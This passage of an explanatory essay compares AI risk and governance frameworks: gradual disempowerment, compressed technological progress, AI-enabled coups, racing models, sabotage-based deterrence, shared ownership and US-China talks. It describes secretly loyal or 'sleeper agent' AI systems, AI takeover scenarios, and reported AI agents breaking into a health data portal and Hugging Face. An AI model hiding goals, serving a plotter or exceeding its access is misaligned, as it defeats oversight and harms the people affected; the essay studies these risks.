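AI could weaken all three. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions may lose business to firms that don't. AI systems can write, recommend and increasingly read cultural material, so an idea could spread because it suits machines. An automated police force would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues call the result *relative* disempowerment if people stay comfortable but lose influence, and *absolute* disempowerment if they can no longer get necessities such as food, land and energy.

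### Following the tax money

The link between taxes and representation shows how one change leads to the next. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, with 60 going to wages and 40 to profits, and the government taxes both at 30%. AI then triples output but halves total wages, and the government pays households 60 units to compensate for the lost wages. These invented figures ignore any shares that households own.

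| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 270 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Government payments to households | 0 | 60 |
| Household income after tax | 42 | 81 |
| Share of household income that comes from the government | 0% | 74% |

Households are almost twice as rich, and the government still has 30 units for everything else, but households have lost most of their bargaining power. Before, a general strike would have stopped production and cut off most of the government's revenue. Now it threatens only about a tenth of that revenue, so the government risks less by neglecting schools or restricting protest. Households, meanwhile, could lose a great deal if they offend the government. The companies that pay the other 90% can use their profits to lobby for rules that let them automate further.

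Redistribution solves the economic problem here by making people depend on the state at the same time as the state stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can often ignore their citizens. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it was a democracy first, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, ministries and army. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state stops depending on citizens in one way, but Kulveit and colleagues are worried about the state no longer needing them in other ways too.

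### Why aligned systems would not be enough

Even if every AI in this scenario does exactly what its user wants, together they still produce an outcome that hardly anyone would have chosen. One might help a manager cut costs by replacing staff, another might help a company win a tax break, and a third might help a ministry prevent riots. None of them deceives anyone or seeks power for itself. Aligning an AI with its user does not reduce the competition that made the user want these things. A manager who holds back out of concern for democracy bears all the losses from that decision and barely changes the outcome.

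This is also where the two frameworks conflict most directly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the danger of losing control to act as a natural check on automation. That check works when an AI loses its owner money, but not when workers slowly lose political influence, because the firm that automates doesn't bear that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that if a person has to approve every decision, a less safe competitor may win. But if they are right that supervising AI will employ a large part of the workforce, companies and states will still need people, and the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe won't get far.

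People could lose power even if they still owned the companies and elected the governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ownership doesn't guarantee power in a period of rapid growth, and cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost influence to industrialists while keeping its land. That example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute, since the aristocrats did not starve. Owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Voters could keep the right to choose politicians, but those politicians could rely on AI to draft laws, interpret them and explain what was possible.

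If the AI systems are aligned, they could also warn people about what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this, and propose AI delegates that argue for people's interests and tools that help large groups to bargain. But a warning doesn't change anyone's incentives, and a country that slowed down alone might fall behind the others. This part of their case is weaker, because societies have often overcome such incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries, including meatpacking, mining and aviation, in which competition eroded safety until regulation stopped it. The best reply is that governments needed the workers those laws protected. If so, people have to secure their position while they still have something to bargain with, and slow diffusion would give them more time to do it.

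*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted. Mass unemployment could provoke a revolt or a ban long before the state stopped needing people. Kulveit and colleagues give no date or probability of their own. They quote a personal estimate from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put an "additional 50% chance" on human extinction through a gradual loss of control, most of it from events in the 2030s.

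### When trouble would become visible

On the normal-technology view, harms appear early and in specific sectors, as accidents, fraud, lost jobs or biased decisions, and regulators can respond in each sector as problems appear. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this approach has gone badly with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. They propose collecting better evidence through reporting requirements and surveys of how people use AI.

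Gradual disempowerment could look like success for a long time. Output would grow, crime might fall and public services might improve. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. Thompson thought the labour market normal because growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and pay was rising in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. One would expect to see these signs early in either story.

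Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to track other things, such as labour's share of income, how many large corporate decisions AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because firms and countries gain more by evading them as automation becomes more valuable. They say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process altogether.

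Both frameworks favour transparency, and neither relies on alignment alone, but they differ over diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage it by training workers, opening up public data and removing legal uncertainty, because they think wide use spreads both the benefits and the means of defence. For Kulveit and colleagues, each of those measures could also hasten the point at which institutions no longer need people.

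## Preparing for many challenges at once

Kulveit and colleagues ask what institutions will do once they no longer need people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) worry that institutions will have too little time to respond. They argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, so governments would face a century's worth of new weapons, political crises and moral questions in those ten years.

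One thought experiment squeezes the century after 1925 into ten years to show what facing many challenges at once might be like. Technology moves faster, but people don't think or negotiate any faster. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the US government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

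### How much research a century takes

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the Jones equation to technology as a whole:

*growth rate of technology = constant × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)*

*S* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. As in the software model, the exponents allow for duplicated work and for ideas running out. When research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its average since 1930, technology improves by 1.25% a year. To fit a century of this progress into a decade, technology would have to improve by 12.5% a year.

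Because of duplicated work, reaching ten times the pace takes about 21.5 times as much research effort. Ideas then run out ten times as quickly, so effort has to grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace, or about 29-fold over the decade. Together, these two increases require a little over 600 times as much effort by the end of the decade. If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double roughly every year.

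The decade starts when AI contributes as much research as all human researchers together. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades and possible well within one. In their conservative scenario, training runs then stop growing and no software intelligence explosion occurs. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power available to run AI doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By their equation, that growth produces roughly three centuries of progress.

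The supply estimate in this calculation could be much lower without changing the conclusion. The calculation assumes that an algorithm that halves the cost of training a model also halves the cost of running one. A note in the paper suggests that halving the running cost takes a fourfold gain in training efficiency. With that adjustment, the conservative scenario gives a 100,000-fold increase, still far more than 600. Someone could also reject the software intelligence explosion entirely and still expect a century of progress in a decade.

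### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The calculation depends much more on the assumption that AI thinking can replace human research. *S* counts researchers, who also build equipment, run experiments and wait for results. Even some of the thinking, such as choosing experiments, may be hard to replace, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

MacAskill and Moorhouse account for physical work by weighting thinking at 70% and physical labour and equipment at 30%. If the physical side doesn't grow, a 600-fold increase in research effort requires about 10,000 times as much thinking. Their conservative scenario includes a thousand times more thinking than that.

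But their formula lets enough thinking make up for any shortage of experiments, which is equivalent to setting σ, the elasticity of substitution in the software model, to exactly 1. The table keeps their other numbers and lowers σ. It assumes a fixed amount of physical work and, generously, unlimited AI thinking from the first day.

| σ | Most progress that fits into a decade |
|---|---|
| 1 | No limit |
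| 0.9 | About 230 years |
| 0.8 | About 80 years |
| 0.5 | About 18 years |

The claim fails once σ drops below a threshold somewhere between 0.9 and 0.8, unless the physical side of research also expands. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for science as a whole, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI research alone include some above that range and some below it.

Research may also be harder to divide among millions of AI systems than the exponent of 0.75 implies. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version of the model in which each tenfold increase in researchers adds only a fixed amount to the pace of progress. In that version, ten million times as much effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, and they concede that their case "no longer seems clear". Progress reaches that pace only at the end of the decade, so the average is about seven times, even without counting the slowdown as ideas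 run out.

They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. They also argue that average progress is what matters, so mathematics and computer science could make up for slow fields such as drug development. That last argument is weak, because a century of progress in mathematics, with little in medicine or engineering, would not resemble the century after 1925, and most of the weapons and spacecraft they worry about have to be built and tested.

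Regulation adds delays that more thinking can't remove. In 2020 the FDA held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine nearly a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the FDA had to give 15 days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to weaken such rules, since a country that waived permits for factories could soon have most of the world's industry. That is plausible for factories, but much of the delay in medicine comes from waiting to see how patients respond. Regulation would also slow the benefits more than the dangers, because people building biological weapons wouldn't follow the approval process.

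### Feedback through software, chips and factories

The physical limits would matter less if AI could also expand the physical economy. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops, which they expect to start in the order shown.

| What AI improves | Delay in each cycle | Chance that progress accelerates through this loop alone | Room for growth in effective compute |
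|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and make new chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build a chip factory | 80% | 5 factors of ten on Earth, and 9 more using all the Sun's energy |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. If robots can do all the work of mining, construction and manufacturing, twice as many robots can build new ones twice as fast. Any improvement in the robots' design then makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become scarce. The percentages don't account for regulation or war. They come from *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which the same authors call a rough research note.

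An explosion could therefore still happen even if the software loop is too weak. It might start at about the pace of recent years and become extremely fast only after robots have built many new factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill say few people have thought about strategy for a transition like this.

Different kinds of intelligence explosion would favour different actors. An explosion driven by software alone would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms, probably American companies and perhaps just one of them. If progress also needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence, because their firms make chips or the machines and materials for them. If it needed many more factories, power would spread further, and countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would have an advantage. If software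 improvements alone could not sustain rapid progress, everyone would have more time and there would be less danger of a single winner, but authoritarian governments might benefit because they can force their populations to save and invest more.

### Challenges beyond misalignment

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenge" for any development where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, on a scale from human extinction to the best possible civilisation. Takeover by misaligned AI is one. They also list:

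- new weapons, including engineered diseases, swarms of tiny drones and much larger nuclear arsenals
- seizure of power by a small group
- technology that lets a regime or ideology make itself permanent, such as AI police whose loyalty never wavers
- the legal and moral status of AI systems that might be conscious
- ownership of resources in space
- competition that rewards the most reckless companies and countries, or gradually pushes people out of decisions
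- AI persuasion that spreads falsehoods, or makes people so suspicious that they ignore good advice
- failure to share the new wealth or use it well

They expect the list to be incomplete, since hardly anyone in 1925 could have predicted the main problems of the following century.

### How a small group could seize power

Kulveit and colleagues fear that states will gradually stop needing soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, fear that someone will remove them deliberately. For example, a president could replace soldiers with robots that obey him personally. He wouldn't need to replace all of them, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

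Once AI does an AI company's research, the head of the company could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, without any employee knowing. Those systems would pass this loyalty to their successors, and an army might eventually buy some of them to control its weapons. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Secret loyalty would be harder to detect in a much more capable system. A few people could also keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and break into military computers.

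Successful alignment doesn't remove the danger of an AI-enabled coup, because a plotter wants an AI that reliably does what he intends. If alignment has failed without anyone noticing, he might take power and then lose it to the AI. A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup attempt would make an AI takeover easier, since the plotter would have to trust his AI systems with power and could not easily use other people to check them.

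Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit it for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the best systems. They want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person to control enough of it to stage a coup. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while trying to seize power. The most valuable safeguards are therefore those that no one can remove without the consent of several parties, and they are easiest to agree on before anybody knows who would benefit from removing them.

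### Early rules for space and digital minds

The growth figures are a reason to make space law a priority. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth, so an economy that kept doubling would eventually outgrow the planet. The first country to expand into space could come to dominate the others without attacking them or making them poorer. Other governments would have no obvious moment to object, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a clear legal ban would make those governments more likely to intervene while they still could.

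Whoever settled other star systems first could make an early lead permanent. Sending a one-kilogram probe to each of ten billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that settled star systems would be easy to defend, though they know of no standard analysis of the question. They propose an agreement that, at least for a while, nobody sends missions beyond the solar system without broad international consent.

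In 2025 they expected major new space agreements by around 2027 and saw a chance to influence them. They based this mostly on private correspondence with senior international civil servants, so the date is uncertain. A country powerful enough to ignore a treaty also probably wouldn't obey one. Still, the last major agreement on space has lasted almost 60 years, and countries give up very little by banning something nobody can do yet.

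Rules for digital minds are harder to write, because nobody knows which AI systems, if any, are conscious. The systems' own statements may not help, because companies can earn money from AI companions that appear to have feelings and can avoid obligations by training other systems to deny having any. If each copy of an AI could vote, the system that copied itself fastest would have the most power. Rights to own property or refuse work might give AI systems less reason to rebel, but could also help them gain power legally. MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly want more research before companies create such systems in vast numbers.

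### What can be left to later AI

If superintelligent AI is on the way, much of today's work may be wasted. Somebody who spends years searching for a drug that a later AI finds in an afternoon has helped only the patients treated before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend working on a problem now only if it meets at least one of three conditions:

1. The problem will arrive before AI can solve it. A coup may need less capable AI than a takeover by AI acting alone, because the plotters already have money, authority and allies. If they succeed, they will control the superintelligence that might have removed them.
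2. A chance to act will disappear. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the leaders in office when the explosion begins may stay for most of it. The United States and China could also agree now that the winner of a race will share power. Each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources to a one-in-five chance of having them all, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to share.
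3. Early work will make AI's help come sooner, reach more people or be more honest. In early 2025, American and British officials working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models available to the public.

The conditions rule out very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse put off only a few late-arriving technologies from their list, such as nanotechnology and tools for reshaping human preferences, and they still want a few experts in those. Governments therefore have a long list and few priorities. MacAskill and Moorhouse's better answer is to start with measures that would help with many problems at once, such as AI tools for forecasting and checking arguments.

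One of their suggestions conflicts with this advice. They say faster algorithmic progress now would make the change less abrupt, because it would leave less room for a software explosion later. But the change would also start sooner, leaving less time for the treaties and institutions they want.

### If misaligned AI makes the rest irrelevant

Many people who expect superintelligence think that only alignment matters. They argue that a misaligned AI would take over, leaving humans no say in questions such as who owns the asteroids, while an aligned AI could solve the other problems for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse's three conditions are a reply to the claim about aligned AI, since such an AI can't recover an opportunity that has already passed or disobey the person it is aligned with.

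The first half depends on how likely a takeover is. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares consider it close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. MacAskill, as quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks the risk is high but not extremely high (1% to 40%, for example) and that people should work on many fronts at once. At 40%, MacAskill and Moorhouse's long list makes sense, because preparing for the other problems would still matter in six cases out of ten. At 95%, the list looks like a distraction, because that preparation would matter in only one case out of twenty.

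Even if the risk of AI takeover is high, the other problems affect which alignment plan is wise. For example, merging all advanced AI work into one project could reduce the pressure to skip safety tests, but whoever ran that project would be in an ideal position to seize power.

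## Races and deterrence between rival developers

Merging rival projects makes sense only if competition makes developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a small mathematical model of that effect. In the model, the teams can together make a disaster likely even though each of them wants a safe outcome.

### Trading safety for speed

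Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Besides the number of teams, *n*, the model has four quantities:

- **Capability (*c*)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum.
- **Weight of skill (µ)** is that maximum. If µ is 10, skill can separate two teams by far more than any shortcut could. If µ is 0.1, a weak team can beat a strong one by taking slightly more risk.
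- **Safety (*s*)** is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins.
- **Enmity (*e*)** is how much a team minds a rival's success.

The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

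Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. This adds about 0.8 percentage points to its chance of winning without a disaster, because its AI works safely about 80% of the time. The cut also subtracts half a point from that chance, because the AI is one point more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where the team wins. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the two are equal.

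This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The general formula is *s = µ/(en)*, capped at 1. In the example, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team has a one-in-four chance of building a safe AI. If both had taken complete precautions, each would have had a one-in-two chance.

Armstrong and his co-authors' equations give the following chances of disaster. Each row after the first changes one number:

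| | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk falls when teams are less hostile or when skill matters more. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With hostility *e* = 0.5 and importance of skill µ = 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams but 0.5% with five.

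### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Surprisingly, teams are generally safest when they know least about capabilities. If every capability is public, the leader can work out the highest safety level at which it would still win. At an enmity of 1, that level equals its lead. A team with a capability of 0.7 facing a rival with 0.4 can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still finish first if the rival takes no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%. A lead above 0.5 would make the leader more careful than it would be without this information, but only one in four races in the two-team example has a lead that large.

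Lower enmity lets a developer with the same lead choose a higher level of safety. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader in this example can choose 0.6, because its rival would rather lose to a fairly safe AI than win with a very unsafe one.

When teams know only their own capabilities, a weak team takes more risk because it has little chance of winning otherwise. This moves its score closer to those of stronger teams, so the stronger teams cut their own precautions to stay ahead. In the two-team example, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only 0.5.

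This complicates the case for transparency. Eth and Davidson want developers to disclose their software progress to trusted outsiders, and the race model is a reason to choose outsiders who won't share that information with rivals. But in the model, the danger comes from information about capability. If teams could check each other's precautions instead, they could agree to keep them high, and in the example both would double their chance of building a safe AI.

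### What the race model leaves out

The model includes no way for teams to check each other's precautions. It also consists of a single race, so a team can't punish a rival for cutting corners or learn from a near miss. In many repeated games, players cooperate because they expect future rounds. This incentive would help during years of gradual progress, but less if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage and no later round took place.

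The teams count only their own payoffs, so they ignore harm to everyone outside the race. One reader in the forum discussion *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator. The discussion also includes the objection that teams may have to make an AI safe in some respects before it is useful. This is true of faults that customers notice, since an assistant that deletes files would sell badly, but not of a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

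Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a team can be completely safe if it accepts being slower. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a team could win by a wide margin, take every precaution it knows of and still cause a disaster. The model therefore measures the danger that competition adds to the alignment problem. It gives no dates, but its equilibrium depends on how far apart the teams are. OpenBrain is in a similar position in *AI 2027*, where it has only a narrow lead over China.

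### Deterrence by sabotage

Teams in this model can respond to a rival only by going faster, but a state could also try to stop the rival. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, built a strategy on that possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

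1. A state that controlled a superintelligence could dominate all the others.
2. A state that built one and lost control of it would endanger everyone.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in either case.
4. They could secretly corrupt its training runs, attack it openly over the internet or bomb its data centres.
5. A state that expects this has little reason to try for dominance in the first place.

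*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, for a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The name is modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The paper argues that the great powers are already close to this standoff, and it proposes ways to keep it stable, including a clear ladder of escalation, data centres far from cities and more transparency about what happens inside them.

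MAIM would change the payoffs in the race model, because a developer gains little by finishing first if rivals destroy its AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats MAIM as an alternative to racing, in which each side slows the other down. MAIM also requires knowing how close rivals are, which is the same information that made the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions if speed is its only option, but a state that can sabotage the rival could do that instead.

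### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Deterrence works by making an action too costly to be worth taking. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* draws on the research on deterrence for its basic conditions: a clearly communicated red line, and a credible threat to impose a cost on anyone who crosses it. The other side also has to be able to see the crossing. Nuclear deterrence meets these conditions much more easily:

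| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What states want to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| How they would notice | Satellites and radar detect the missiles | Intelligence agencies look for signs of progress |
| When they respond | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | A training run or a data centre |

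In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford objects that MAIM has no equivalent of the clear red line in nuclear deterrence. AI improves gradually, so there is no single event like a missile launch to respond to. States might draw the line at the full automation of AI research, but companies are automating that research a few tasks at a time. OpenAI's "research intern" would presumably be permitted, but nobody can say which of its successors would cross the line. States that set the line too early would have to attack ordinary research, while setting it too late might leave them no time to respond to a software intelligence explosion.

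Detecting when a rival crosses the threshold may be even harder. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the deterrence proposal underestimates how hard it is to track a rival's progress. Satellites can find a large data centre, but a software intelligence explosion could happen inside an existing one. A government that sees only buildings and power lines might miss the decisive project or attack a harmless one.

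Deterrence depends on how much a state stands to lose, too. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a state, that its project would otherwise succeed, and that it would lose 5 if the project were sabotaged. The project is worth trying unless rivals have more than a 95% chance of stopping it. If the state stood to lose 1,000, as it might if it faced nuclear retaliation, a chance of about 9% would be enough to deter it. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why sabotage has to be far more reliable than a nuclear threat to deter a state. In practice, sabotage often only delays a project. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

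States could threaten worse attacks, but those threats would be less credible and would increase the danger of war. Moving data centres away from cities would make a threat to attack them more believable, because fewer people would die, but it would also give a nervous government less reason to hold back. According to *Against racing to AGI*, deterrence would become dangerously unstable if developers made their systems very hard to hack or sabotage, because missiles would be the only threat left.

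*The jackpot jinx* goes further and claims that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, so it encourages miscalculation. "Never" is too strong, since a state that was sure to be caught and stopped would have no reason to try. But the objection is sound when detection is unreliable, because each side's best move then depends on a guess about the other's secret progress, and a wrong guess could start a war.

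Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into lasting dominance. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals whatever anyone thinks of MAIM, and that the right measures could turn this temptation into stable deterrence. They are probably right about the temptation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe the response as *preventive* sabotage, and states have often attacked unfinished weapons programmes. But those attacks happened because deterrence had failed or had not been tried. To show that MAIM would be stable, its supporters still need to identify a line that states can recognise and a way to tell who has crossed it.

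MIRI concludes that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Even a stable version would only postpone superintelligence, giving researchers more time to work on alignment. The proposal doesn't specify how much time they need or who could then safely build superintelligence.

### Sharing the winnings

Another approach is to make losing the race less bad. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies build AGI while people and governments all over the world buy shares in them. His proposal has five parts:

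- wide international shareholding
- protection against governments seizing the companies or their profits
- stronger corporate governance
- a government framework for responsible development, perhaps with a public-private partnership
- further international agreements, as far as they are desirable and feasible

Others have proposed a new international organisation or a national programme like the Manhattan Project. Bostrom points out that his open global investment model is close to what already exists, and he offers it for comparison without a very high level of conviction. He thinks it fits the incentives of the people involved better than its main rivals do. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* explains that the model also relies on property rights, which people have tested for a long time, while a newly designed institution would have no track record.

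In the race model, shared ownership lowers enmity. Suppose each team's backers own 30% of the other team's company. They then get 70% of the value of a safe AI if their own company builds it and 30% if the rival does, so enmity is about 0.57. With two teams and µ = 1, this shared ownership lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 12.5% if neither team knows either team's capability, and from 67% to 46% if both teams know both.

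That calculation treats AGI as a source of profit. A government that fears a rival's army won't feel much safer just because its citizens receive dividends from the company that supplies that army. Shares pay out only while the host country, most likely the United States, honours them, and a country with a decisive strategic advantage could stop honouring them without fear of retaliation. Kulveit and colleagues' argument that ownership doesn't guarantee power in a period of rapid growth also applies here.

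Shares also go to people who can afford them. Foreign governments could invest for their citizens, but poor countries would still get little unless somebody gave them a stake. Investors may push for faster development, and the proposal relies on regulators and corporate governance to resist that push. A single company would concentrate power, while several would still face some pressure to race.

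### American and Chinese contacts after September 2026

The United States and China are the most likely rivals in all three models. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore not specifically about machines that surpass people.

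The channel bears most directly on MAIM, because states that expect sabotage may mistake an accident for an attack. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who warned that if something similar happened between the United States and China, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it had not attacked on purpose. Even the developer may not know at first that its agents caused a breach, as OpenAI didn't when its agents broke into Hugging Face. But MAIM also relies on covert sabotage, and a government that had corrupted a rival's training run would have a strong reason to call it an accident. Greater use of such methods by both sides would make it harder for either to believe what the other said through the channel.

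The two governments also have to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He adds that each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

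The next contact came at a regional summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Afterwards, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations.

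It is hard to tell how much the agreement binds either government. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

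If both sides kept to the new understanding, a person could stop a limited act of retaliation from escalating automatically, which would make one of MAIM's conditions more plausible. The understanding would not set a red line for AI research or give either state a way to see whether the other had crossed it.

In the race model, these talks would have to lower enmity or allow teams to verify each other's precautions. Exchanging test methods could be a first step towards verification, if each side later let the other see some results. The United States is mainly trying to widen its lead. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The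 Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

In the public-information version of the model, a wider lead makes the leader safer only if the leader uses it to take more precautions. Chip controls that widen the lead may also increase enmity between the rivals, which can cancel the safety benefit. For example, if the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety level stays at 0.5.

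Bostrom's proposal assumes that rivals would let each other own a substantial share of their leading AI companies, which these US-China contacts have barely addressed. Bessent has described a bilateral Board of Investment to discuss market access for American companies and predictability for Chinese ones. This falls far short of letting Chinese citizens hold shares in OpenAI. The US government won't let Chinese companies rent the best American chips, so it seems unlikely to let them own part of the laboratories that use those chips.

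## Halting or slowing development

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that everyone would lose a race to superintelligence, and that governments should stop anyone from building it. Deterrence and shared ownership, by contrast, are ways to manage a race that somebody eventually wins. The heads of the leading AI companies now say that development should slow down but not stop.

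### The argument for stopping

The book's argument has four premises:

1. **Companies grow AI instead of designing it.** Engineers write a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output scores well. They understand the program but not the numbers, so they can't look up what the system is trying to do.
2. **Training doesn't fix the goals that result.** It rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.
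3. **A superintelligence with other goals would defeat humanity.** It would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and people could no more beat it than an amateur could beat the best chess program.
4. **There is no second attempt.** Developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over. If the first system strong enough to do so has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to correct them.

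Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Much of their argument comes from Bostrom, but it doesn't require a fast take-off or a single winner. Bostrom worried that developers would specify the wrong goal, while Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't reliably give a system any particular goal.

They illustrate the second premise with human evolution, where natural selection plays the role of training. Selection rewarded our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet it produced people who enjoy sweetness and sex for their own sake. Early humans ate fruit and had children, so their behaviour matched what selection rewarded. The difference between their desires and that reward became obvious only when their descendants could invent artificial sweeteners and contraception.

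### Whether developers can shape a system's goals

MacAskill objects that developers have advantages natural selection lacked. They can test a system in thousands of invented situations, change its training when they dislike the result, and start again. A system could also have slightly wrong goals without aiming to seize power.

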